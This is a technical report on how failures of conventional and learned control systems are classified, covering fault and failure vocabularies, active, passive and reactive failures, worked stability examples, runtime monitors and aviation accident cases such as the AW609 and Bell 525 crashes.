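# How failures of learned control systems are classified

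## Control loops, learned controllers and the vocabulary of failure

An automatic controller measures what a physical system is doing, compares the measurement with a target, and issues commands to reduce the difference. Autopilots, cruise controls, robot arms and the temperature controls in chemical plants all work this way. Engineers have long classified the failures of such controllers, and they use the classes to decide what should monitor a controller and what should take over from it. They developed most of these classes for controllers written by hand as equations and switching logic. Many newer controllers learn some of their behaviour from recorded data or by trial and error, and it is less clear how well the old classes fit their failures.

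### The feedback loop

In *Fundamentals of Linear Control*, de Oliveira uses a gas water heater to show how the parts of a control system fit together. The thermostat measures the temperature of the water in the tank and turns on the burner if the water is colder than the set temperature. The burner heats the water, the thermostat measures it again, and the cycle repeats. The tank of water is the plant, the physical system under control, which could also be an aircraft or a robot arm. The burner is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. The thermostat is the sensor and also contains the control law, the rule that turns measurements and settings into commands, though bigger systems keep the two separate. The heater's control law is to run the burner below the set temperature and stop it above.

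On a fly-by-wire airliner, the control law is a large piece of software that takes in the pilot's stick movements and measurements of the aircraft's motion, and computes how far each control surface should deflect. The loop still has the same structure, which matters for failures because a wrong command changes the plant, the changed plant changes the next measurement, and the controller then reacts to that measurement. Sometimes the loop corrects the problem by itself, but it can also make it worse. Stengel points out in the 1990 survey *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control* that a controller with failed loops can destabilise a plant that would have been stable without it.

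### Where learning enters the loop

A learned controller gets some or all of its control law from fitting to data or from trial and error. The fitting usually adjusts a neural network, a flexible mathematical function that may have millions of parameters. Learning can enter a control loop in at least four ways.

In imitation learning, engineers record the measurement oₜ at each moment and the command aₜ that a skilled operator gave. They then look for parameters θ of a policy π (the usual word for a learned control law) that minimize the sum of ‖π_θ(oₜ) − aₜ‖² over the recording. No term in that sum refers to the plant. A policy can do well on it and still respond badly in situations the operator never encountered. Vision-language-action models, the large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motions, get much of their skill by imitation.

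Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of demonstrations. The policy sends commands to a plant, usually a simulated one because simulated crashes do no damage. The simulator returns the plant's new state and a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. After many attempts, the engineers copy the policy to the real machine. The designers' goals enter training mainly through the reward, and the physics mainly through the simulator, so a mistake in either can end up in the control law.

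A learned component can also supply an input to a control law that is not learned. For example, a network might use camera images to estimate how far a car is from the middle of its lane, and pass the estimate to a conventional steering law, which uses it like any other sensor reading. If the estimate is wrong, the car may leave the road even if the steering law is sound.

The last approach is a control law that keeps adjusting in use. Stengel's 1990 survey covers controllers that detect a failed component and change the structure or parameters of their own laws to compensate, and it ends with neural networks. Such controllers are awkward because their laws may change after passing the tests. Engineers more often freeze the parameters of a learned policy before they release it.

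Conventional and learned control overlap. Engineers also tune handwritten control laws against test data, and learned policies often run inside handwritten limits. But engineers can usually explain which requirement a term in a handwritten law serves, which is rarely possible for one of the millions of parameters in a learned policy.

### Fault, error and failure

Suppose a programmer types the wrong calibration constant into an electronic water heater, so the computed temperature is ten degrees too high. The burner shuts off early and the shower is lukewarm. Engineers in every field would be inclined to call the lukewarm shower a failure, but they disagree about what to call the steps that led to it, and even about the order of those names.

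FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on airliner systems, defines an error as an omission or wrong action by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) already defined an error as a mistake. *List of Potential Errors in Flight Control Laws* (Chernetsov and Laabs, 2023), a note written at the Technical University of Berlin for a project of the European aviation regulator EASA, quotes an aviation industry guideline's definition of a fault. A fault is the manifestation of an error in an item or system, and it may lead to a failure.

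Researchers on dependable computing put fault before error, while some aviation sources put error first. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value before anything uses it. Some aviation writing also puts fault first. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001), which is about aircraft electronics, uses the order fault, error, failure.

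The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has yet another arrangement in its online vocabulary. The entry in Electropedia for *fault* (2015) describes an inability to perform as required, due to an internal state. A failure, in Electropedia, is a loss of that ability and an event that results in a fault, so that failure comes first. There is one entry for *error* (2024), a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and another for *human error* (2015), a discrepancy between what a person did and what the person intended or ought to have done. Applied to the water heater, the three vocabularies come out like this:

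| Step | Aviation, after FAA and Chernetsov and Laabs | Dependability, after Avižienis and colleagues | IEC, after Electropedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer types the wrong constant | error | mistake that introduces a fault | human error |
| The wrong constant sits in the program | fault | fault, dormant until the program uses it | fault |
| The computed temperature is ten degrees too high | no term of its own | error | error |
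| The shower runs lukewarm | failure | failure | failure, if the heater ever worked properly |

The qualification in the last cell matters because the IEC definitions, read strictly, count something as a failure only if an ability is lost. A heater that left the factory with the wrong constant has a fault but has never failed, and the same is true of a policy that never learned to handle a crosswind. Other definitions exclude learned controllers in different ways. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption and uses "malfunction" for an intermittent irregularity, so a driving policy that swerves for one second and recovers has only malfunctioned. Stengel limits failures to components that break or misbehave, treats improper design as a separate issue, and holds that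 software does not fail as such.

This report uses definitions broad enough to cover all these cases. A fault is a defect: a broken part, a wrong line of code, a missing requirement, a gap in the training data, or unsuitable learned parameters. An error is the wrong internal state that an active fault causes. A mistake is something a person did wrong, although "development error" keeps its aviation sense of a mistake in requirements, design or code. A failure is a lasting or brief loss or corruption of the function that the controller delivers, even if the controller never performed better.

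Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the function that people needed, which may differ from the written specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification. They accept that failures judged this way "can be subjective and disputable". The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 is at least partly consistent with this view, since a note to its definition of failure, reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, allows that a failure can result from an incorrect specification.

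The terms "failure mode" and "failure condition" are less contentious. A failure mode is the way a failure appears, such as a burner that stays lit. A failure condition is an aviation term for the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The FAA's definition takes into account the phase of flight, adverse weather and other outside events, so one mode can lead to several conditions. For example, an elevator command that freezes for two seconds may be a nuisance during cruise but fatal just above the runway.

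### Four questions about one failure

A failure can be classified by what the output did, what caused it, whether it can be detected, and what happens next. If a burner stays lit after the water is hot, its output has stuck at "on". The distinction between active failures, in which the controller issues a wrong command, and passive failures, in which it stops contributing, also describes the output. The cause could be a corroded sensor, which is labelled "random", or an incorrect calibration constant, which is labelled "systematic". Detecting the failure may depend on a second thermometer. A safety valve may then cut off the gas, or the water may boil. Terms such as "fail-operational", for a system that carries on with its task after a failure, describe what happens at this stage.

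An answer to one of these questions seldom settles another. Engineers may know the failure mode, such as an actuator running to its limit, without knowing whether a wire broke or a requirement was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults and failures separately. They sort faults by eight two-way criteria and find that 31 of the 256 theoretical combinations are likely. They sort failures by what is wrong with the output (its content or its timing), whether a warning signals the failure, what its consequences are, and whether all users of the output receive the same wrong thing, which they call consistency. Consistency is irrelevant to a heater with one burner but matters a great deal when several flight computers have to agree on a common input.

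Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Hitt and Mulcare describe faults at four levels: a short circuit in a component is physical, an output stuck at zero is logical, an incorrect value is informational, and a hardover, in which an actuator runs to its limit, is a failure of the system. All four could describe the same event. Avižienis and colleagues generalize this: the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. In the car with the learned lane estimate, a wrong estimate is already a failure of the network. For the steering law it is an external fault, and the car as a whole has not failed until it drifts. Whether "the controller" failed therefore depends on which part of the car the term refers to.

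### Why engineers sort failures

Chernetsov and Laabs needed failures for testing a monitor, an independent program that checks a flight control law while it runs. The laws were too complex and had too many functions for them to list every possible fault, and accident and incident reports provided few usable cases. They therefore grouped failures by the erroneous commands that the law produces, regardless of where in development the mistake arose. They planned to simulate representative cases from each group in the flight situations where they would do the most harm. The monitor's designers can use the classes to determine what it has to detect and to keep the number of tests manageable.

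Redundancy depends even more directly on the class of failure. Stengel explains that with two identical channels, comparing them shows that one has failed but not which one. With three, the system can always use the middle value, so a single failed channel never controls the plant. If each channel fails with probability p during a flight, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three fail is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about three in a million, more than 300 times lower than the chance that a single channel fails.

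The gain depends entirely on the channels failing independently. That is a fair assumption for parts that wear out, which is why Avižienis and colleagues accept identical channels as protection against physical faults. A repeatable design fault is present in every copy, so they call for separately designed channels to protect against it. Even separate designs may not be enough. Chernetsov and Laabs describe the usual arrangement in flight control, where dissimilar computers implement a single set of requirements and compare their outputs. The comparison catches hardware faults and coding mistakes but misses a wrong requirement, because every computer implements it faithfully. Three copies of one trained network, given the same inputs, would likewise compute the same wrong command, so voting would not detect the error.

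Independence can fail in hardware too. The ISO 26262 vocabulary (ISO, 2018) gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps using a false temperature.

The class of a failure also determines what counts as evidence of safety. For hardware, engineers can estimate failure rates and calculate with them, but the FAA's fail-safe principle still requires them to assume that any single component will fail, however improbable that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. For mistakes in requirements and design, the FAA relies on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct them before the aircraft enters service. Certification authorities have warned, in a position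 paper that Chernetsov and Laabs quote, that such assurance alone is "not necessarily sufficient", which is why the Berlin project was looking for an independent monitor.

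## Active and passive failures

In an active failure, the controller's wrong command moves the plant, while in a passive failure its command is zero, frozen at an old value or absent. For example, a cruise control fails actively if it opens the throttle by itself and passively if it shuts off and lets the car coast. Engineers in different fields define these terms differently. Chernetsov and Laabs use "active" more narrowly, for an error in a flight control law that disturbs the output regardless of the inputs. They contrast it with "reactive", for a wrong response to the inputs, and have no passive class.

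Aviation safety assessments similarly distinguish malfunction from loss of function. The FAA's *Control Systems* (2024), guidance on the flight controls of airliners, includes both in its definition of a failure. Under *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European advisory text, a loss or malfunction must be less probable the more dangerous its consequences are. A passive failure corresponds roughly to a loss of function, and an active failure to a malfunction. The match is inexact because some malfunctions, such as a false warning in the cockpit, don't move anything.

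Other analysts use more than two categories. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, they consider what happens if a function is absent, operates incorrectly or inadvertently, or works at reduced performance. A radar that transmits unexpectedly because an interlock has broken is an example of inadvertent operation. A weak ventilation system is an example of reduced performance. It fits neither the active nor the passive category well, because the fan still moves air, but less than it should.

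### What a failed actuator does

Active and passive failures are easiest to tell apart at the actuator. When engineers plot the position of an aircraft's control surface against the position it should have had, a few shapes, or signatures, recur. Both the FAA and Chernetsov and Laabs describe these signatures in similar terms, but neither classifies them as active or passive, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

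| Signature | What the control surface does | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway (hardover) | moves without a valid command, possibly to its mechanical limit | active |
| Transient runaway | starts the same way, but returns to the right position once a monitor has caught the failure | active, then sometimes briefly passive |
| Offset | follows commands, shifted by a fixed amount | active, although feedback still works |
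| Oscillation | swings around the commanded position | active if the swing does not depend on the plant's motion |
| Jam | stays at one position | passive, but may keep pushing the aircraft |
| Floating surface | moves freely with the airflow | passive |
| Restricted control | follows commands up to a reduced limit | passive beyond that limit |

A runaway is the clearest example of an active failure. Chernetsov and Laabs summarize the investigation report on one that occurred in a Falcon 7X business jet during its descent to Kuala Lumpur in May 2011. A soldering defect in an electronic control unit caused the unit to drive the horizontal stabiliser, the large trimming surface at the tail, in the nose-up direction. The defect also caused the unit to send the monitoring systems a signal showing movement in the opposite direction, so they detected nothing. The motor kept running after the stabiliser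 had reached its limit, until it overheated and tripped a temperature monitor. Control then switched to a healthy channel, which brought the stabiliser back. The active failure was in the stabiliser's own control unit, since the aircraft's flight control laws had never commanded the movement.

The FAA points out that a runaway's speed and extent, and whether it is permanent or transient, depend on the monitors and limiters around it. The same broken part could therefore cause a transient runaway on one aircraft and a permanent one on another. The surface may also float briefly before the healthy channel takes over, in which case the active failure becomes passive during recovery.

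Oscillations are harder to classify as active or passive. For their simulations, Chernetsov and Laabs assume swings of less than 10% of full deflection, at 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. Even small swings can be dangerous, because the critical natural frequencies of the aircraft's structure lie between 2 and 6 cycles per second. If faulty electronics generate the swing on their own, the failure is clearly active. But the FAA also lists a destabilised control loop as a possible cause, and in that case each command is a response to motion that earlier commands caused. A recording of the surface's movement can look the same in both cases.

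A jam can act like an active failure, because a control surface that has stopped moving can still push the aircraft, depending on where it stopped. The FAA expects manufacturers to consider jams at any position that the surface normally reaches, and it derives that range from service experience. Control systems jam about once in one to ten million flight hours, and the threshold for "extremely improbable" is less than once in a billion, so the FAA considers it reasonable to include the largest deflections expected in 1,000 flights. For roll control in flight, its standard criterion is the deflection that keeps the aircraft rolling at 12 degrees per second, up to half of the control input. An aileron that jams there will keep pushing the aircraft into a roll. The FAA also notes that a jammed valve could cause a surface to run away, in which case the same failure is a jam at the valve and a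 runaway at the surface.

A floating control surface moves only because the air pushes it, so passive is the natural label for this failure. A surface with restricted control follows small commands but stops short on large ones. A pilot may not discover this until a gust or an evasive turn requires a larger movement.

Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, give a model that puts several of these signatures into one equation. For a single actuator, it comes to

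u_f = σu + (1 − σ)ū,

where u is the command, u_f is what the actuator delivers, and ū is a value that the controller cannot influence. At σ = 1 the actuator is healthy. At σ = 0 it delivers ū whatever the command is. If ū is zero, the result is a zero command, if it is the last healthy value the result is a freeze, and if it is the largest possible value the result is a runaway. Values of σ between 0 and 1 represent partial losses. An offset needs an extra added term, because the actuator still responds fully to the command.

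In this equation, a complete passive failure and a runaway differ only in the value of ū. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents stuck ailerons and rudders similarly, using a number from −1 to 1 that gives the fraction of full deflection at which the surface has stuck. At 0 the surface is centred, and at 1 it has gone hard over. Engineers can vary this number when training a policy to cope with such faults, without deciding which values count as active.

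### Three failures on two plants

A small example shows how much the consequences depend on the plant. Suppose x is the plant's distance from its target, and |x| must not reach 2. The plant obeys x' = x + u, where x' is the change in x per second and u is the command. Without control, the plant moves away from the target and speeds up as it goes, like a pole balanced on its end. The healthy controller applies u = −3x, which gives x' = −2x, so any deviation dies out. The controller fails when x is 0.1, where the healthy command is −0.3.

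If the command has a constant value c from then on, the solution is x(t) = (0.1 + c)eᵗ − c. A runaway at c = 5 reaches the limit when eᵗ = 7/5.1, after about 0.32 seconds. With a zero command, x grows as 0.1eᵗ and takes about 3.0 seconds to reach the limit. The command frozen at −0.3 first pushes x toward the target, which it passes after about 0.4 seconds. The healthy law would have reduced its command as x approached the target, but the frozen command stays at −0.3, and x reaches −2 after about 2.4 seconds.

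The same control law, starting state and failures can also be applied to a plant that returns to its target by itself, x' = −x + u. A constant command c makes this plant settle at x = c.

| Failure | Plant that needs control (x' = x + u) | Plant that settles by itself (x' = −x + u) |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway, u = 5 | reaches 2 after 0.32 s | reaches 2 after 0.49 s |
| Frozen command, u = −0.3 | reaches −2 after 2.4 s | settles at −0.3 |
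| Zero command, u = 0 | reaches 2 after 3.0 s | returns to 0 |

Whether a passive failure is safe therefore depends on the plant. Both passive failures are harmless on the stable plant but fatal on the unstable one, though they take longer than the runaway. An active failure is not always fatal. For example, a runaway that stopped at u = 1.5 would leave the stable plant at x = 1.5, inside the limit.

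The moment of failure also matters, because a freeze during a hard correction is, for practical purposes, a runaway. If the command freezes at −5 while the controller is correcting a large deviation, x = 1.67, the unstable plant overshoots its target and reaches −2 after 0.74 seconds. The stable plant does so after 0.80 seconds.

Freezing the command is sometimes better than cutting it to zero, although it was worse in the table. With a steady load of −1 on the unstable plant, like the weight on a robot arm, the healthy law holds the plant at x = −0.5 with a command of 1.5. If the command freezes there, the plant stays balanced until something disturbs it, whereas cutting the command to zero makes x reach −2 in 0.69 seconds.

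An offset has a milder effect than a stuck command because the controller keeps responding. Adding an offset of 1 to the healthy control law for the unstable plant gives u = −3x + 1, and the plant settles at x = 0.5. A command stuck at 1 would drive the plant to the limit in about one second.

Verhaegen and colleagues use the same unstable plant to show the effect of a partial loss. Their controller responds to both the present error and its accumulated sum. It tracks a slowly varying target without difficulty until the actuator loses half its effectiveness and the loop becomes unstable. If k is the fraction of effectiveness that remains, the characteristic equation is s² + (1.5k − 1)s + 5k = 0. Oscillations therefore die out only if 1.5k is greater than 1, which means the actuator must lose less than a third of its effectiveness. With the law u = −3x, the same plant remains stable until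 the loss reaches two thirds, since x' = (1 − 3k)x. A weakened actuator never moves without a command, so it seems closer to a passive failure, but with their controller it produces growing swings that could pass for an active one.

### Losing a stabiliser in flight

A helicopter is a real example of a plant that needs constant control. HeliSAS, an autopilot and stability augmentation system, steadies the helicopter so that the pilot can let go of the cyclic, the stick that tilts the main rotor. Its operating handbook, Genesys Aerosystems' *HeliSAS POH 4th Edition* (2023), warns that helicopters are unstable, so the pilot must take control immediately if a failure disconnects the system. Such a disconnect resembles the zero command in the example.

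The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has written special rules for installing HeliSAS. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions Airbus Helicopters*, the system's control functions are non-critical on the EC120B because that helicopter met the requirements without it, but the possible failure conditions are more severe than those the existing rules were written for. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Robinson R66 raise the same concern. A pilot who knows that the system is off can fly without it, but installing it adds the danger of a wrong command, or of a sudden disconnect while the pilot's hand is off the stick.

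Chernetsov and Laabs judged one kind of passive failure on an airliner to be acceptable. Their flight control law includes protection functions that keep the aircraft away from dangerous speeds, bank angles and angles of attack. They left out cases where a protection fails to activate, reasoning that the pilot is responsible for staying within the limits and that the missing protection is not hazardous in itself. That is reasonable for an aircraft with an attentive pilot, but it would be hard to defend for a learned controller that flies with nobody on board.

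### Other meanings of the same words

"Active" and "passive" have several other meanings in safety engineering, some of which are independent of the one above. In fault-tolerant control, the design of controllers that keep working after something breaks, they describe the defence rather than the failure, so a passive controller may have to cope with an active failure. As Verhaegen and colleagues explain, a passive fault-tolerant controller is a single fixed control law, made insensitive to the faults its designers anticipated. An active one, like the self-adjusting controllers in Stengel's survey, diagnoses the fault and changes its law or switches to another.

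Verhaegen and colleagues find that passive designs usually handle only a limited set of faults, often those with small effects, and lose some performance in normal operation. Active designs need time to gather evidence about a fault, and a wrong diagnosis can destabilise the system.

Learned controllers can be active or passive. The aircraft policies trained for stuck ailerons and rudders are active because they assume that a description of the fault is available in flight, for example from a module that compares commanded and measured actuator positions. Wardell (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based, Passive Fault Tolerant Control*, calls his controller passive because it does not rely on fault detection. He trained neural networks on a wide range of fault and cyber-attack effects and tested the controller on a simulated system of four water tanks. It kept or regained control better than the active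 controller he compared it with, and responded without waiting for a diagnosis. Wardell takes this as evidence against the view that passive designs require the faults to be known in advance. His controller does not need to identify which fault or attack has occurred, but someone still had to choose the effects it trained on, and a simulation of four tanks is a narrow test.

The nuclear industry's single-failure criterion, which requires safety systems to work despite any one failure, uses "active" and "passive" to describe components. A pump that has to start or a valve that has to move is an active component, while a pipe or a tank is a passive one. A pump that fails to start is therefore a failed active component, although its failure is passive in the control sense. Power-grid analysts call a failure active if it trips the protective breakers and so disconnects healthy equipment as well,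 as a short circuit does. They call it passive if it does not trip them, as when a line goes open-circuit.

The psychologist James Reason used "active failures" for the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, such as pilots and nurses. He contrasted them with latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers built into the system long before. In his terms, a badly chosen reward in reinforcement learning would be a latent condition, even if it caused a runaway.

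### Time to react and the choice of monitor

The most practical use of the distinction is to estimate how long a pilot or backup has to respond. The FAA calculates a pilot's delay by adding the times needed to recognise the failure, react and operate any disconnect switch. Recognition should normally count as at least one second. Reaction time is one second in manual flight and three seconds in automatic flight above 1,000 feet. The total, excluding the time to operate the switch, is therefore at least two seconds in manual flight and four on autopilot.

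On the example's unstable plant, the runaway reaches the limit in 0.32 seconds, too fast for any pilot to stop. If the command freezes or goes to zero, a pilot flying by hand has slightly more time than needed to respond, but a pilot using autopilot would respond too late.

An automatic monitor can respond sooner, but it has to detect the failure from a discrepancy. Suppose a monitor recomputes the healthy command, −3x, and trips when the actual command differs from it by more than 1. It detects the runaway, an active failure, immediately, but with only 0.32 seconds left. It takes longer to detect the passive failures, but more time remains when it does. It detects the frozen command after about 1.0 second, with 1.5 left, and the zero command after 1.2 seconds, with 1.8 left. On the stable plant, the monitor does not trip for the zero command, because the healthy command would never exceed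 0.3. The failure could go unnoticed until a disturbance required the controller to act.

The standard response to a runaway is to disconnect the failed controller, which replaces an active failure with a passive one. This is enough on the stable plant. If a monitor cuts the command to zero 0.1 seconds after the runaway begins, x reaches 0.57 and then falls back. On the unstable plant, x has reached 0.64 by the time of the cut and still reaches the limit about 1.1 seconds later. The disconnect delays this by less than a second, and another controller has to take over before x reaches the limit.

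The active class also makes testing easier. Chernetsov and Laabs put six simple errors, such as reversed signs, altered limits or added offsets, into the code of their flight control law, one at a time. In every case, the elevator began to run away without pilot input, and three of the errors took the aircraft beyond its structural load limits. The errors were in different parts of the software, but their effects were so similar that Chernetsov and Laabs recommend simulating active failures by overriding the law's output directly. The evidence is limited to six hand-picked errors, all of which affected pitch. One took effect only after 20 seconds, when the aircraft was fast enough to activate the faulty high-speed protection. Chernetsov and Laabs saw no oscillations but thought them possible and advised testing for them.

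Classifying a failure as active or passive does not identify its cause. The two categories also fit poorly when a controller still responds to its inputs, but too weakly, too strongly or too late.

Classifying a failure as active or passive also requires knowing what the right command would have been. In the example it was −3x, so a command of zero at x = 0.1 was plainly a failure. A policy that learned to turn camera images into motions usually has no such formula to check against. If a robot arm stops halfway to a cup, its computer may have crashed, or the policy may be computing a command of zero motion at every step. The motors receive nothing useful in either case, but a monitor that only checks whether the computer is running would detect only the crash. If the arm moves, engineers may have to judge whether the command was wrong from where the arm ends up. Handwritten control laws present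 the same difficulty when the requirement itself is mistaken.

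## Failures that depend on the controller's inputs

Chernetsov and Laabs call a failure reactive if it occurs only in response to particular inputs, and active if it needs no particular input. For example, if a programmer reverses a sign in an autopilot's response to gusts, the aircraft flies normally in still air, but when a gust tips it to the left, the autopilot rolls it further left. Even a long series of tests can miss a reactive failure if none of them supplies the input that triggers it.

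### Six classes of control-law failure

Chernetsov and Laabs looked for failures in the "normal law", the full-featured control law of the VFW614-ATD, a fly-by-wire demonstrator based on a regional jet. They assumed that the much simpler backup, the "direct law", contains no errors and that the sensor readings are correct. Their scheme therefore counts a wrong response to correct inputs as a reactive failure, but not a sensible response to a false reading.

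The division between active and reactive failures is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Chernetsov and Laabs say that the pilot cannot influence an active failure, but they allow its size and timing to vary with the inputs. They require a reactive failure to depend strongly on at least one input, which may be a pilot's command or a measurement of the aircraft's motion. Reactive failures include every unstable control loop, as well as errors that make a pilot more likely to set off oscillations by trying to correct them.

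They also divide failures by the function that goes wrong. The mode logic decides which parts of the law are in use, for example whether the aircraft is on the ground or in flight. The normal control functions handle pitch, roll and yaw within the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which the aircraft usually operates. The protections take over near the edges of that range. Combining the two divisions gives six classes, with examples such as these:

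| Function | Active failure | Reactive failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mode logic | the protection against high angles of attack switches on in normal flight and pushes the nose down | the bank-angle protection switches on and off many times in quick succession |
| Normal control | the pitch trim moves the horizontal stabiliser until the elevator can no longer counter it | the yaw damper stops damping the Dutch roll, a combined yawing and rolling oscillation |
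| Protection | the high-speed protection switches on correctly but commands the wrong elevator movement | the protection against high angles of attack responds too slowly or too strongly |

An error in the high-speed protection counts as active, even though the protection does nothing until the aircraft flies too fast, because of the protection's position in the control law. On this aircraft, the pilot's stick sets a target load factor, which is lift as a multiple of weight and equals 1 g in level flight. The high-speed and pitch-attitude protections add their own demands to the pilot's. The load-factor protection limits the sum, and a feedback loop then moves the elevator to achieve it. All these protections are on the command path, ahead of the feedback loop, so an error in one of them gives the loop a wrong target but does not change how the loop responds to the aircraft's motion. Similarly,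 the offset in the last section's example left the plant stable but made it settle in the wrong place.

This reasoning holds only for the load-factor loop. The high-speed protection takes airspeed as an input, and its elevator command changes the airspeed, so it forms a second, slower loop. If the command has the wrong sign, it pushes the nose down when the aircraft is too fast, making it faster still. This failure looks reactive if the loop considered is the one through airspeed. *Test Conditions for Evaluation of FCL-Monitor Effectiveness* (Chernetsov, 2023), written six months after the original classification, lists errors in all the protections as reactive.

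### Why reactive failures can stay hidden

The unstable plant from the last section, x' = x + u, shows how much depends on the inputs. Its healthy law is u = −3x, and |x| must not reach 2. If a fault weakens the law to u = −0.5x, the plant obeys x' = 0.5x. A deviation of 0.1 then grows as 0.1e^(0.5t) and reaches the limit after 2 ln 20, or about 6.0 seconds. That is twice as long as with no control, because the weakened law still pushes x toward zero. If the fault instead reverses the law to u = 3x, the plant obeys x' = 4x, and the same deviation reaches the limit after about 0.75 seconds.

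If the plant starts at exactly x = 0, neither fault shows at all. The healthy law, the weakened law and the reversed law all command zero, and nothing moves. A runaway needs no such starting deviation:

| Failure | Time to the limit from x = 0.1 | From x = 0.001 | From x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened law, u = −0.5x | 6.0 s | 15.2 s | never |
| Reversed law, u = 3x | 0.75 s | 1.9 s | never |
| Runaway, u = 5 | 0.32 s | 0.34 s | 0.34 s |

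A real plant never stays at exactly zero, and if it is unstable, even the smallest disturbance eventually exposes either fault. The plant that settles by itself, x' = −x + u, tolerates faults better and is therefore harder to test. With the weakened law, it follows x' = −1.5x instead of x' = −4x, so every deviation still dies out, but more slowly, and a tester would have to time the recovery to notice the fault. With the reversed law, it follows x' = 2x and goes from 0.1 to the limit in 1.5 seconds.

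The monitor in the last section trips when the command differs from −3x by more than 1. With the reversed law on the unstable plant, starting from 0.1, it trips after 0.13 seconds and leaves 0.62 seconds for a backup to act. With the weakened law, it trips after 2.8 seconds and leaves 3.2 seconds. At x = 0, the monitor does not trip under either law because the command is the same as −3x.

A law can also respond too strongly. In the example, commands act without delay, so a stronger law only makes deviations die out faster. Real commands take time to act. If each command reaches the plant 0.2 seconds late, the healthy gain of 3 still works, but a gain above about 7.2 produces growing swings, because each correction arrives after the plant's state has changed and pushes it too far the other way. The Berlin researchers later included this kind of excessive gain among the failures they used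 to test monitors.

### Six errors in the simulator

Chernetsov and Laabs tested only the active half of their scheme in simulation, using the six coding errors mentioned in the last section. Each run began in steady flight under the error-free direct law, and after one second the simulator switched to a normal law that contained one error. The pilot made no inputs and the air was undisturbed.

| Location of the error | Class | Result |
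|---|---|---|
| Limit on the elevator command | active, normal control | runaway, with a load factor as extreme as −4 g |
| Load-factor demand computed from the stick | active, normal control | runaway, then a reaction from the angle-of-attack protection after about 1 s |
| Limit on the combined load-factor demand | active, normal control | runaway |
| Compensation for turns | active, normal control | runaway to more than 4 g, then the same protection reacted |
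| Logic that switches on the angle-of-attack protection | active, mode logic | runaway to more than 4 g, then the same protection reacted |
| Load-factor demand computed by the high-speed protection | active, protection | no effect for 20 s, then nose down, passing the never-exceed speed after 25 s |

Chernetsov and Laabs give load factors only for the three cases that exceeded the structural limits. Chernetsov later treated load factors below −1.5 g, or of 4 g and above, as catastrophic for this aircraft with its flaps retracted, basing these limits partly on engineering judgement. At −4 g, the wings push the aircraft downwards with four times its weight.

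The last case shows why the boundary between the classes is hard to draw. The pilot did nothing to trigger the failure, so it counts as active in that respect. But it appeared only when the measured airspeed was high, and a 15-second test would have missed it.

For reactive failures, Chernetsov and Laabs suggest simulated pilots, experiments with real pilots, altered input signals and control loops with less damping. They note that some cases may also require changes to the code. Overriding the control law's output, their shortcut for active failures, would not work because the wrong output has to follow from how the aircraft is moving.

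### Two test flights and a soldering defect

Chernetsov and Laabs put only two real cases in the reactive class, both fatal test-flight accidents. In one, on 30 October 2015, a prototype of the AW609, a civil tiltrotor that can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane, began to swing from side to side during a high-speed dive over northern Italy. The pilot rolled against the swing, but a function that coordinates turns in normal flight converted this input into yaw that was in step with the swing and made it larger. The swings grew until the rotors struck the wings and the aircraft broke up.

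According to AINonline's *AW609 Final Accident Report Issued* (2017), Italian investigators attributed the crash to a combination of the oscillations, control laws that could not keep the aircraft under control, and an engineering simulator that did not predict the event. The helicopter magazine Vertical reports that the first two prototypes had both oscillated before, but less severely, and that the motion had seemed slight and self-damping. The aircraft had already reached 285 knots with its modified tail fin and rear fuselage, and it reached 293 knots for the first time on the accident flight.

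The AW609's control law did not malfunction during the dive. Its turn function had worked in ordinary flight but became dangerous when a pilot corrected a particular oscillation at a particular speed, a combination outside what the designers knew about the aircraft. Chernetsov and Laabs describe the accident as an example of an unsafe requirement or an incomplete specification. The simulator could not reveal the error because it did not reproduce the aerodynamics that triggered it, and controllers trained in simulation can have the same problem.

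The other accident, in Texas on 6 July 2016, involved a Bell 525 helicopter. The crew were testing the loss of one engine at high speed. The main rotor slowed, and the crew stopped the decline but did not get the rotor back to its proper speed. The airframe then began to vibrate six times per second. The vibration entered the controls through the pilot's arm on the collective (the lever that changes the pitch of all the main rotor blades together) and through the sensors that measure attitude and heading. The control laws responded to both inputs, which sustained the vibration. The rotor blades flapped so far that they struck the tail boom, and the helicopter broke up.

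The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Chernetsov and Laabs quote, found that the control laws lacked protections against such feedback loops growing, and that nobody had predicted the vibration during development. The case fits the reactive class well because the laws amplified a motion that had to start elsewhere. The phrase "reacts erroneously" fits less well, because the law was supposed to follow the collective lever, just not at six cycles per second.

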